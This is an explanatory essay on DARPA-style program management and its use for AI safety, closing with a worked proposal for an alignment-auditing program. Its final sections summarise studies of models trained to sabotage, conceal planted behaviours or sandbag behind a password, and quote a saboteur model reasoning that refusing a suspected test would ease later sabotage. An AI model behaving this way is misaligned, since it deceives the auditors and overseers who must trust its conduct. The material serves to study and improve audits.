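# ARPA-style program management and its use for AI safety research

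## What is an ARPA-style research agency?

An ARPA-style research agency is a public funder that gives a technical expert a budget, a few years and wide freedom to pursue one ambitious goal through outside research teams. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958 and later renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The US government later created similar agencies for intelligence and energy, and the British government created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) for science and technology in general.

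Funders of academic science usually choose projects by peer review. Researchers propose their own projects, a panel of other scientists ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for those near the top. At the National Science Foundation, a large American funder of university research, program managers generally inherit existing programs, must send proposals to review panels, and choose mainly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. Once a grant begins, the researcher who proposed the work largely runs it, and the grant ordinarily lasts its full term.

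An ARPA program is a set of research projects with a fixed budget, an end date and one technical goal, which a single program manager chooses. In 2016, for instance, DARPA invited proposals for an experimental spaceplane with a booster able to carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days, as DARPA (2016) recounts in a description of its own methods. DARPA set this target and let bidders choose how to meet it. The agency pays outside teams, which it calls "performers", to do a program's research. A program manager may ask other scientists to review the bids but doesn't have to, and can move to end a project that is going badly.

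In *ARPA*, a set of slides on the model, Fuchs (2019) separated two choices that this contrast combines: where the ideas come from and who controls the work once it has begun. She compared DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical scientists. The institute lets investigators come up with the ideas and pursue them freely, while DARPA starts from a mission and gives its program staff power over the execution. A funder could mix the two, for example by naming a mission and then leaving the scientists alone, so evidence for one half of DARPA's method doesn't necessarily support the other.

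The argument for relying on one expert is that committees avoid risk. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), a think-tank paper, cites studies in which federal funders proved risk-averse even with a mandate to support innovative work. It also cites Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, who thinks the model works in large part because the people who design the research also control the money. DARPA gives the example of an engineer who claimed that a new armour would make military vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The experts DARPA consulted advised against the idea because they thought a factor of two was probably the limit. DARPA paid for the work anyway and reports that survivability rose by a factor of ten. The example shows that a panel can be wrong, but DARPA doesn't say how many times it overruled its advisers and lost the money,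 and without that number nobody can say whether overruling them is worthwhile. Peer review also offers some protection against one person's blind spots.

### From ARPA to DARPA

Defense Secretary Neil McElroy established ARPA on 7 February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agency began with space technology, ballistic missile defence and solid propellants. The Defense Department kept it separate from the armed services' research organisations so that it could fund ideas that met no existing military requirement. It was renamed DARPA in 1972, became ARPA again for a few years under President Clinton, and has been DARPA since Congress changed the name back in 1996. Its funding helped produce the internet (in its first form, the ARPANET), stealth aircraft, miniature GPS receivers and drones. DARPA funds prototypes that show an idea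 can work, and leaves it to the services, other agencies and companies to develop them into systems that soldiers can use.

According to DARPA, Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The latest official staff count, from the fiscal 2024 financial report, is about 250 government employees (DARPA, 2024). Nearly 100 of them were program managers, who together oversaw about 300 research and development projects. In 2016 DARPA had about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs, so these numbers have changed little, though "projects" and "programs" may not be quite the same unit. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2024 number of program managers gives somewhat more than $43 million a year for each.

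Most of that money goes to applied research and technology development rather than basic science. In fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, basic research received 15 per cent of DARPA's funding, up from 3 per cent in 1996, while applied research received 39 per cent and advanced technology development 44 per cent. DARPA has thus mainly turned principles that scientists already partly understood into working technology. This matters for anyone who hopes to use its methods on a problem whose principles are still in dispute.

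### The features usually credited

Accounts of DARPA's success usually credit some mix of these features:

- a small and flat organisation
- limited terms for program managers
- autonomy for program managers
- outside performers in place of in-house laboratories
- programs of fixed length
- tolerance of failure

Much of the support for these claims comes from DARPA itself. The agency attributed its success to limited tenure, a sense of mission, trust and autonomy, and a readiness to risk failure, and backed this mostly with remarks by its own managers. The Congressional Research Service lists the same four factors as DARPA's explanation and takes much of its detail from DARPA.

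**Size and structure.** At DARPA, the only managers between a program manager and the head of the agency are the directors and deputy directors of six technical offices. DARPA officials contend that this structure spares them the internal rules that slow other parts of the government. But some of the agency's speed comes from powers granted by law. In 1989 Congress allowed DARPA to use "other transactions", agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, which help it work with companies that would not otherwise deal with the government. In 1998 Congress allowed it to hire scientists and engineers directly, for terms of up to six years and at higher pay than it could otherwise have offered. A new agency can adopt DARPA's management structure on its own but needs legislation to get these powers.

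**Limited terms.** Program managers generally stay for three to five years, and DARPA prints the leaving date on their identity badges. The short terms are meant to bring in new ideas and encourage risk-taking, since managers have no career at the agency to protect. One office director put turnover at 25 per cent a year. DARPA also sees a benefit in losing institutional memory, because long-serving staff sometimes cite an old failure as proof that something cannot be done when new tools have since made it possible. Its example is stealth aircraft, which became practical once engineers had new radar-absorbing materials and computers that could keep an unstable airframe in the air. But the Congressional Research Service reports complaints that DARPA duplicates work because it lacks institutional memory. It also reports a concern that program managers find their successors among people they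 know, which may narrow the range of ideas and help explain why most program managers are men.

**Autonomy.** Office directors at DARPA say that a program doesn't happen unless a program manager wants it badly, however much the office would like to see it. But the agency's director and deputy director must approve every new program, and a program manager needs the agreement of superiors to start or end a project. The claim to test is therefore that one expert proposes and runs the work and a very short chain of people can refuse it, which is a narrower claim than talk of "trust" suggests.

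**Outside performers.** DARPA has no laboratories and funds other organisations to do its research. A Congressional Research Service analysis of estimates for fiscal 2020 found that industry did 62 per cent of this research by value, universities 18 per cent, and federal laboratories and other government bodies 11 per cent. Nonprofits, federally sponsored research centres and foreign organisations did the rest. A program manager can assemble teams that have never worked together and disband them afterwards without dismissing any staff. But the agency depends on what outsiders are willing to do and what they are willing to show it.

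**Fixed length.** A DARPA program lasts three to five years on average. Program managers often divide the work into numbered technical areas (TA1, TA2 and so on), each with its own performers. In a program to develop a new aircraft, one area might cover the engine and another the control software. Before the work starts, program managers also set milestones, which are results due by set dates, and further funding may depend on meeting them. One program that fell short, Airborne Launch Assist Space Access, aimed to put small satellites into orbit cheaply using a rocket that a conventional aircraft would carry to high altitude. Tests showed that the propellant was dangerously volatile, and commercial firms were meanwhile lowering launch costs on their own. DARPA ended development of the rocket at the end of 2015.

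Critics of short programs usually object that hard problems take longer than five years, and DARPA's history gives this objection some support. William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, analysts of the agency whom the Congressional Research Service cites, attributed DARPA's success partly to its long-term support for whole families of technologies. If they are right, the five-year limit applies to individual programs, and longer-term work depends on successive program managers choosing to continue in the same direction.

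**Tolerance of failure.** DARPA's Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 was an unmanned craft designed to glide back to earth at twenty times the speed of sound. Both of its flights, in 2010 and 2011, ended after about nine minutes instead of the planned thirty. DARPA still named the man in charge its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. Congress has been less tolerant, at least when the objection was not technical. In 2003 it restricted spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to find terrorists by searching a very large database, after members of Congress and civil liberties groups objected that it threatened privacy. An earlier director had canceled a "mechanical elephant" for carrying loads through the jungles of Vietnam before Congress could look at it.

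Failures are also hard to interpret as evidence. DARPA does not aim for a 100 per cent success rate in passing its projects on to users, because it would take such a rate as a sign of too little risk. That is reasonable, but one would expect many failures from either bold or bad choices. Telling them apart requires comparing the value of the successes with the cost of the whole portfolio.

DARPA applies nearly all of these features to nearly all of its programs, so its record cannot show which of them explain its success. Some of that success may have other causes. Bonvillian and Van Atta also pointed to DARPA's close ties with the leaders of the Defense Department and its role as a first customer for new technology, and a civilian agency does not gain either by adopting a management style. Agencies that copied DARPA under other conditions are a better test. Issues in Science and Technology's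 *A New Model for Philanthropy?* counts the American ARPAs for energy and intelligence as successful copies, but adds that governments have had trouble creating ARPAs.

### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what a model will do. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Interpretability is research on how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system meets a stated specification. For example, engineers might prove that a railway junction's software never gives two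 trains a green signal for the same stretch of track. The proof would cover only what the specification mentions, so it would not help if the specification left out a set of points.

The ARPA model appeals to people concerned with AI safety because it seems to address several difficulties in their field. Researchers disagree about which approaches to alignment are promising, so a panel that ranks proposals by consensus may reject work that one well-informed person would fund. Some of the more ambitious ideas need mathematicians, software engineers and testers to build parts that fit together, which separate grants seldom achieve but a program with technical areas can require by contract. Frontier models also change within months, which favours a funder that can start quickly and stop early. ARIA has tried the model in Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to obtain mathematical guarantees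 about what AI systems do, and the United States is trying it in AI Forge, which covers interpretability and control. The model fits AI safety least well in its use of milestones, the part DARPA is most confident about. It is easy to tell whether a booster has reached orbit ten times in ten days, but alignment researchers have no agreed test of that kind for whether a system is pursuing what its users intend.

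## What does a program manager do from first idea to final test?

A DARPA program manager looks for a technical goal, persuades two levels of management to fund it, chooses outside teams to do the research, and then steers and tests their work. There is no rulebook for the job, and Ranka (2019), who was a program manager from 2008 to 2013, recalls in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that he learned it with help from support staff. He warns that every program manager would describe the agency differently. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta traced the origins of nine programs and found several typical patterns but no single process.

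### Recruitment and the search for an idea

Joshua Elliott, who managed programs at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, told Ruiz (2023) in *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the biggest part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program. DARPA traditionally wanted people with ambitious ideas, drive and communication skills, and gave little weight to management experience. Ranka was a laboratory scientist with almost no management experience when one of DARPA's offices vetted him and sent him to meet the agency's director. He started work three weeks later on a two-year contract that DARPA could decline to renew. In the early 2000s, the director personally decided on every appointment and often sent candidates away with more questions to answer.

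A newly hired program manager still has to get a program approved, which Ranka says can take anything from a few weeks to years. Elliott estimates that nine times out of ten, the manager ends up with a modified version of the original pitch or with something else entirely. Many also begin by managing someone else's program. In *Program Management at DARPA*, Jackel describes arriving from machine learning with no direct experience of robotics and taking over two robotics programs that were about to end. He spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, worked out what was limiting the robots, and then proposed three programs of his own.

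Program managers also use this time to visit military bases and laboratories and to hold workshops. Fuchs examined what they gain from these visits and workshops in a 2010 paper, *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. She studied one DARPA office, the Microsystems Technology Office, between 1992 and 2008, and followed four technologies for making better computer chips. She interviewed about fifty program managers, office directors, academics and people in industry, and compared their accounts with archives, publications and patents.

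One of her cases concerned silicon-germanium, a semiconductor material. A professor in Los Angeles showed a program manager how one of its electrical properties changed with the share of germanium, but he had only two data points. The manager told him "two dots don't make a program". The next day the professor faxed a chart with a third point, and he received a small grant. The manager then telephoned a scientist at IBM, learned that IBM was studying the same effect, and gave him about $2 million. The manager may have been the only person who knew about all of this work then. DARPA later required the researchers to present their results to one another at workshops, although scientists at the front of a field tend to guard their early findings.

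Fuchs identified five things that program managers did: they found a direction, funded separate researchers working on the same theme, built a community among them, vouched for the technology to other funders, and left others to sustain it. Vouching for the technology could matter as much as the money. A program manager told her that DARPA's backing persuaded IBM to spend its own funds, and a professor said that National Science Foundation money usually came after DARPA's.

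Social network theorists call someone who connects otherwise unconnected people a "broker". Fuchs thought this term understated the program manager's role, because a program manager also chooses where the research should go and may make researchers compete to get there. In one such contest, the manager paid IBM to develop chips on a thick film of silicon and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop them on a thin one, and both succeeded.

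Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, the share of DARPA's money that went to universities fell by nearly half, established companies led many of the teams, and funding depended on reviews every six to nine months. Yet Fuchs found program managers still doing the same five things, now mainly to coordinate companies. She concluded that earlier writers had missed these habits because they concentrated on DARPA's culture and structure. Her evidence is good on how program managers work but weaker on how much difference they make, because two of her four technologies had already reached commercial production and she had no comparison group of technologies that DARPA ignored. Her interviewees also disagreed about who deserved the credit. Researchers tended to say that the ideas were theirs, while a former office director stressed the program manager's vision.

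### Approval

Before asking for a full program, a manager will often pay for a "seedling", a quick, inexpensive study to show that an idea isn't absurd. Ranka also expected a manager to have thought through at least one possible solution well enough to estimate its cost and schedule, without requiring bidders to use it. The manager's proposal has to answer the Heilmeier Catechism, DARPA's short list of questions about a program's aims, risks and tests.

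Cheney and Van Atta describe a seedling that worked as intended. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician at Stanford, thought that topology, the mathematics of shape, could help analyse very large data sets. His seedling found patterns in one data set that existing methods had missed, and this result persuaded the director to approve a multi-year program.

The office director coaches the program manager and must agree to the proposal before it goes to the agency's director, who can approve it, reject it or attach conditions. In the 1970s George Heilmeier, then the director, would not let DARPA build its first stealth aircraft without the support of the Air Force, which saw little use for one. A senior Pentagon official had to promise that the money would not come out of existing Air Force programs. Thirty years later Tether rejected a twenty-page proposal for an AI assistant that combined vision,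 language and planning, and demanded that the researchers refocus it on learning, which they did with the same team.

Tether and one of his office directors had thought of that program, and DARPA hired a manager to run it only after the proposals were in. The idea of a program manager as a lone expert with a vision fits only parts of DARPA. Cheney and Van Atta found that program managers were more likely to originate programs in the offices closest to basic science, while the offices that build weapons and aircraft more often took ideas from above.

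### Choosing the teams

Once the director approves a program, the program manager writes a public solicitation that sets out the goals, the measures of success and the rules for bidding. Ranka allows about a month for this, 45 to 60 days for bidders to reply, two months for evaluation and three for contracts. He puts the total at about six months, although these steps add up to at least seven unless some overlap.

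The program manager has the most influence when selecting proposals. Jackel appointed a handful of government employees to read the proposals with him, and they ranked perhaps a hundred. The director then told him how far down the list he could fund. Elliott took his choices to the leaders of his office, who approved them. Jackel received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund and found it painful to see so much wasted effort, since a good proposal takes several people about a month. DARPA later began asking for short papers first, so that researchers with little chance of funding could avoid writing a full proposal.

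The number of teams to fund depends partly on how unsure the program manager is about which technology will work. One program manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to pay for six teams because he didn't know which technology would win. If he had funded only four and all of them had failed, the two he left out might have worked. Another said that he wrote the solicitation so that organisations would choose to work together, and never ordered them to.

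### Steering and stopping

Ranka compares a program manager to a company's chief executive and chief financial officer, with the office director and the agency's director as the board. Jackel reported on each program about once a year and in between "largely had full autonomy". Cheney and Van Atta describe his director, Tether, as unusually controlling, so even a director who interferes heavily in program design may let managers run their programs day to day. Ranka and Jackel agree that program managers have this autonomy, though both are recalling a job they enjoyed.

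Program managers have autonomy from their superiors and supervise performers closely. Elliott's programs held meetings every six months, sometimes with 200 people, and working-group calls five times a week. He also spent whole days at performers' sites going through their work. Jackel helped plan robot trials in the foothills of the Rocky Mountains and suggested ways for the teams to use machine learning.

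These visits can have consequences because performers must meet milestones. Fuchs describes a program on optical communication within computer chips in which performers had nine months to make and demonstrate working devices before they could enter a second phase. After that, they had measurable milestones every six months. A program manager can revise the measures as the research advances, and has a long-term budget with some flexibility. But a manager who wants to move money from one team to another needs an authorised contracting officer to change the contracts, because only such an officer can commit the government's funds. The directors can add money to a program that is doing well, order a change of course, or end it.

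The last phase is usually about transition, which means getting the results adopted by someone who will pay for, use or maintain them. Ranka says only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and are adopted by users, but he doesn't say how he arrived at the figure.

### HACMS, a program in full

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) set out to build software for vehicles that hackers could not take over from a distance. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who later took a post at ARIA, was its first program manager. Her slides for bidders, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), planned for three phases of 18 months each and divided the work into five technical areas:

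- TA1: experts on military vehicles, who would choose the vehicles and apply the new tools to them
- TA2: formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) for operating systems
- TA3: formal methods for control systems
- TA4: integration of the tools and of the finished components
- TA5: a "red team" of professional hackers, who would attack the vehicles to test them

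DARPA planned to group performers from the first four areas into teams. It told them that it would not judge the teams against each other and did not expect to drop any. The teams would instead compete against the red team, which would succeed if it ran its own code on a vehicle, made the sensors give false readings, or stopped the users from completing their mission.

According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), two earlier pieces of software gave DARPA confidence that the idea could work. One was CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) with a proof that it translates correctly. The other was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other software may do. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, eleven proving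 the code correct, and nine more improving their tools. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines. HACMS thus started from a method that had worked on a small scale and with a great deal of labor.

The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. For the aircraft pair, they developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter that everyone in the program could examine. Boeing's engineers then applied those methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

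For the first attack, the red team had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and it found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *DARPA's HACMS Program*, a short retrospective by Fisher, reports that the red team also took control of the helicopter easily.

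**Phase 1.** After 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what the researchers called high-assurance code. They had proved three properties of the system, though not that every line was fully correct. The system was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that misuse memory. It ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. It would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The new software did slightly less than the old, with only about 80 per cent of the satellite navigation in place. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, and could not break in.

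Real vehicles contain software that nobody is going to rewrite, so in phase 2 the researchers added some to the quadcopter, in the form of a camera application running on ordinary Linux. They used seL4 to separate it from the software that controlled the flight. This time the red team started with full administrator's rights over the Linux part. During a flight they destroyed the camera application but could not get out of its partition or disturb the flying. The helicopter flew with similar software 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. The phase 2 result was arguably more useful than the "clean-slate approach" DARPA had originally asked for, because it showed that engineers could protect an existing system by rebuilding only its critical parts.

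In Phase 3, the researchers added software to keep the vehicles inside a set area. In the final demonstration, a maintenance worker loaded malicious code and a camera arrived with malicious code already installed, but neither could make the helicopter leave its zone. Fisher reports that the red team failed in every test after the first.

These are strong results by the standards of research programs, since the attackers knew everything about the design and attended design meetings. But the people who reported them had a stake in them. Fisher started the program, her two co-authors worked at DARPA, and one of them, John Launchbury, had co-written the paper on the programming languages that generated much of the quadcopter's code. Six weeks without a successful attack is also weaker evidence than a proof.

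The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly. They covered only messages that arrived, so they did not prevent anyone from jamming the radio link. An attacker who stole valid credentials could presumably still give orders. The program also excluded attacks that required physical access, at least until the insider tests of phase 3. Fisher and colleagues use CompCert, a C compiler, to illustrate the limits of proofs in general. Other researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs even in CompCert, but only in a part that its author had not verified and in his description of the hardware. Those bugs could still have affected users, even though the proof was valid.

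The later adoption of HACMS is harder to judge. During phase 3 its researchers ran studies with military programs for ground robots, self-driving transport vehicles, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS technologies might help, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system. The quadcopter's code is freely available, and Congress later directed the Defense Department to study the program's methods. This shows interest in HACMS but not routine use. Industry was adopting seL4 by 2017, but seL4 predates HACMS. Fisher and colleagues don't give the program's total cost, so readers can't tell from their account whether the extra security was worth the price. They noted that the strongest proof tools still needed experts with doctorates and could handle programs of only about 100,000 lines.

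### When the program manager chooses badly or leaves

Ranka says that DARPA counts a program as a failure if the program manager misunderstood the problem, set poor measures of success or ignored the risks, but does not blame the manager if the problem was too hard. The directors have to apply this rule even though the program manager probably knows the field better than they do.

Elliott gave an example from AI. Over four years he spent $10 million or $12 million on software that used older language-processing methods to extract causes and effects from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the whole system with one, which worked as well on the first attempt and in some cases a lot better. He called this a technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. Milestones alone might not have revealed the problem, since a team can meet every agreed target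 with an outdated method. Replacing the system required a manager who was watching the rest of the field and was free to throw out his own work.

Other managers may not notice, or may not want to. Jackel's predecessor warned him that people who depended on him for money would treat him like a king, and Jackel found that they never contradicted him. Personal ties can add to the problem. Benjamin Mann, who ran the topology program, had known Carlsson since graduate school, and after leaving DARPA he became a vice president of the company Carlsson had founded to sell the results. Cheney and Van Atta present this as a success, and it may well be one, but when the people involved are this close, few are well placed to say that a program is a mistake. Elliott regretted taking on too many programs at once and being slow to learn how much of the job was managing people.

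A program manager who designs a program as long as HACMS will probably leave before the final test. HACMS was due to last four and a half years, and about six months pass between approval and the start of research. That makes five years, the upper end of a program manager's usual term, before counting any time spent developing the idea. A successor then has to run the program, although Ranka says that people typically join DARPA to pursue their own ideas. HACMS kept its tests when its manager changed, perhaps because Fisher had fixed the phases and the red team's role before the work began. The assistant that Tether refocused on learning also did well under a manager who had not helped design it.

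The greater danger is that a program ends without a successor. Cheney and Van Atta found that DARPA funded AI for about five years at a time, then stopped and later started a new program. They also found that a stop could seriously disrupt the researchers who depended on the money.

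## What is the Heilmeier Catechism, and can an alignment proposal pass it?

The Heilmeier Catechism, which every proposal for a DARPA program has to answer, consists of eight questions. Slightly shortened from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they are:

1. What are you trying to do? Use no jargon.
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
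4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it is working?

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, was an electronics researcher whose earlier work led to the liquid crystal display. At DARPA he received vague proposals for artificial intelligence research, which he summed up as "Give us the money and we'll do good things", according to *Innovation's New Catechism* in Issues in Science and Technology. Every funding order needed the director's signature, but some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders, he told an interviewer for DARPA (2007). Heilmeier began to read every proposal, write questions on it and withhold approval until he had answers. He and his staff argued over the projects and settled on a fixed set of questions.

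Some people who were used to getting DARPA's money objected to the questions. One visitor told Heilmeier that his job was just to get them the money, not to ask them to account for results. Heilmeier believed that DARPA funded good ideas, whichever university they came from. When the interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, he didn't remember and said it would be better to ask how many had changed, but he gave no figure for that either. Heilmeier explains in the interview why he wanted the questions, but the interview isn't evidence that they improved DARPA's choices.

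### What each question catches

ARPA-H, a US government health research agency modeled on DARPA, asks people applying to be program managers to pitch a program by answering an adapted version of the Heilmeier questions. Its guide for applicants, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026), explains what a good answer contains.

The ban on jargon exposes applicants who have a favourite technology and are looking for a use for it. ARPA-H asks for one sentence on the problem and one on what will exist at the end of the program. The question about current practice exposes applicants who don't know their field or who caricature it. ARPA-H's example of bad reasoning is that a problem remains because "nobody is currently doing my cool technology". The applicant should instead name the technical obstacle and say why present methods can't overcome it. When explaining what is new,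 the applicant also has to say why nobody could have done this five years ago and why nobody else will do it in the next five.

"Who cares?" is as much about adoption as importance. ARPA-H asks who would use the result, whether they already want it, and whether the improvement is 2 per cent or tenfold. The questions on cost and time reveal plans that nobody has thought through in detail. ARPA-H expects programs to last three to five years and cost $50 million to $150 million, with two or three phases and a decision after each about which teams continue. It also asks whether the budget includes money for independent checks. For the exams, it prefers a number fixed in advance, such as reaching 70 per cent of the population, to a promise to set one later. The questions on risks and exams should be answered together, because each milestone should test something that might make the program fail.

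DARPA's list has no question about misuse. ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023) added one, along with a question about equitable access for patients. The agency's 2026 guide returns to eight questions without explanation and no longer tells applicants to consider harmful uses of their results among the risks. Jason Matheny wrote his own list while he directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. According to Issues in Science and Technology, one of his questions was whether the agency would regret developing a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it. An alignment program needs a question like this, because anyone who has a test for bad behaviour in AI models can also train a model to pass it.

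### An alignment proposal, question by question

Suppose a program manager wants to find hidden objectives in language models, meaning goals that a model acquired in training but that don't show in ordinary use. Without jargon, the manager might say, "We will build a test that developers can use before releasing a model to find out whether the model is working towards something nobody asked for." The program would produce a procedure, the software to run it, and a score for how often it is right. The proposal doesn't include removing the objective or making the model safe.

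**Current practice.** Developers audit models for hidden objectives before release, mostly by having researchers and AI agents try many prompts and read the responses. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, point out that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that nobody knows afterwards whether an audit found everything.

The proposal can take its baseline from an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic tested its own audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent tested all five, starting from about 700 different instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.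 He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. The agent's summary had exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour.

These saboteurs had no training in concealment, and audits do much worse when models have been trained to conceal their behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent with ten guesses per audit identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits when it could only chat with the models, and in 58 per cent when it also had the best additional tool. Tools for inspecting a model's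 internal workings helped less. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could tell models that hide their abilities from harmless ones. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It also made three harmless models, and could add odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly and had accused all three harmless ones of hiding their abilities. After another 80 hours, in which they were free to train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

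**What is new?** The proposal can build on work by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model further on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but adjust only a random 3 to 25 per cent of the parameters that this training would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns to display it openly, while a model without it mostly doesn't. The researchers divide the strength of the behaviour after this limited training by its strength after full training.

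Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model. Other researchers had found prompts that led it to falsely claim it had run code. With 5 per cent of the parameters, the ratio for these false claims was 0.64. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same researchers had looked for and not found. The method also separated models with a planted behaviour from matching models without one, where ten standard prompting attacks had failed. But auditors still have to guess which behaviour to test for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. A program could fund that comparison, with one technical area for generating good guesses and another for checking them.

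**Who cares?** The obvious customer is a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a government institute may want to check the developer's claims, and a company may want to know what it is buying. These customers don't all need the same product, because a developer can retrain its model and look inside it, while an outsider may only be able to send it prompts. A false alarm delays the developer's release, while much of the harm from a missed objective may fall on other people. The program manager has to choose a customer before setting the exams, because the choice determines how many false alarms are tolerable. There is some sign of demand. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and it noted minor misbehaviour that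 the assessment had missed.

**Cost and time.** The auditors' time is hard to estimate. Bowman spent an average of 24 minutes on each model, while the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' final game spent 48 person-hours. At those rates, auditing a hundred models would take 40 hours or 4,800, and the larger figure is nearly three years' work for one person. The program would also need computing time and a separate team to make the test models. A three-year program with two equal phases would leave time to make a second, harder set of models after the first exam.

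In both exams, an independent team would mix models that have a planted objective with clean ones, without telling the auditors which are which or how many there are of each. The pass marks in this table are illustrative. The last column gives the detection rates and false-alarm rates that each result would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence for each rate separately.

| Test | Planted | Clean | Result or pass mark | Rates ruled out |
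|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 3 found, no false alarms | detection below 37%, false alarms above 78% |
| Mid-term exam | 20 | 20 | at least 15 found, at most 3 false alarms | detection below 54%, false alarms above 34% |
| Final exam | 50 | 50 | at least 45 found, at most 2 false alarms | detection below 80%, false alarms above 12% |

The first row shows that a perfect score on five models establishes little. If a method finds a proportion *d* of hidden objectives, its chance of finding three out of three is *d*³, which is still 5 per cent when *d* is 0.37. With a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance of clearing two clean models is (1 − *f*)², or 5 per cent when *f* is 0.78. Even an auditor who never missed would need 29 models with planted objectives to rule out a detection rate below 90 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. Taylor and colleagues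 say that they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of auditors.

The models also have to differ from one another. The 56 models in AuditBench contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways, and the agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. Repeated audits improve the estimate for those models but provide little evidence about a fifteenth behaviour. The rules must also define in advance what counts as an accusation. Taylor and colleagues required the auditors to put the chance of underperformance at 90 per cent or more for every underperforming model and at 50 per cent or less for every harmless one. Bowman's answers would have met that standard.

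A method that passes the final exam might still disappoint the customer. Suppose that two in every hundred new models have a hidden objective, and that the method detects 90 per cent of them and raises false alarms on 4 per cent of the rest. For every hundred models, it would flag on average about two that have a hidden objective and four that don't. A developer could use such a method to decide which models need a closer look, but not which to scrap.

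### Where the answers weaken

The program's largest technical risk is that success on planted objectives won't carry over to ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because such narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internals. Their results also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An examiner could double the score by choosing a different training recipe, and nobody knows which recipe produces models most like the accidental cases. But Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than accidental cases, because they don't need to reason about it in writing, where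 an auditor could read it.

Adding some natural faults to the final exam would help, but the examiners would have no definitive list of them. Kane and colleagues treated Qwen as having no tendency to lash out because a large search found no prompt that caused it. If the search missed one, an alarm that they would count as false would be correct.

A model may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. METR thought this could have weakened Anthropic's assessment. In one transcript from the saboteur experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning that a request might be a test, and that refusing it might build trust and so make later sabotage easier. It then refused. The examiners could train some of the models to behave well whenever a prompt looks artificial, and count those separately. The limited training that Kane and colleagues use may be less exposed to this problem, because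 the auditor doesn't have to recreate the situation in which the behaviour appears. However, they did not test it against models that recognise audits.

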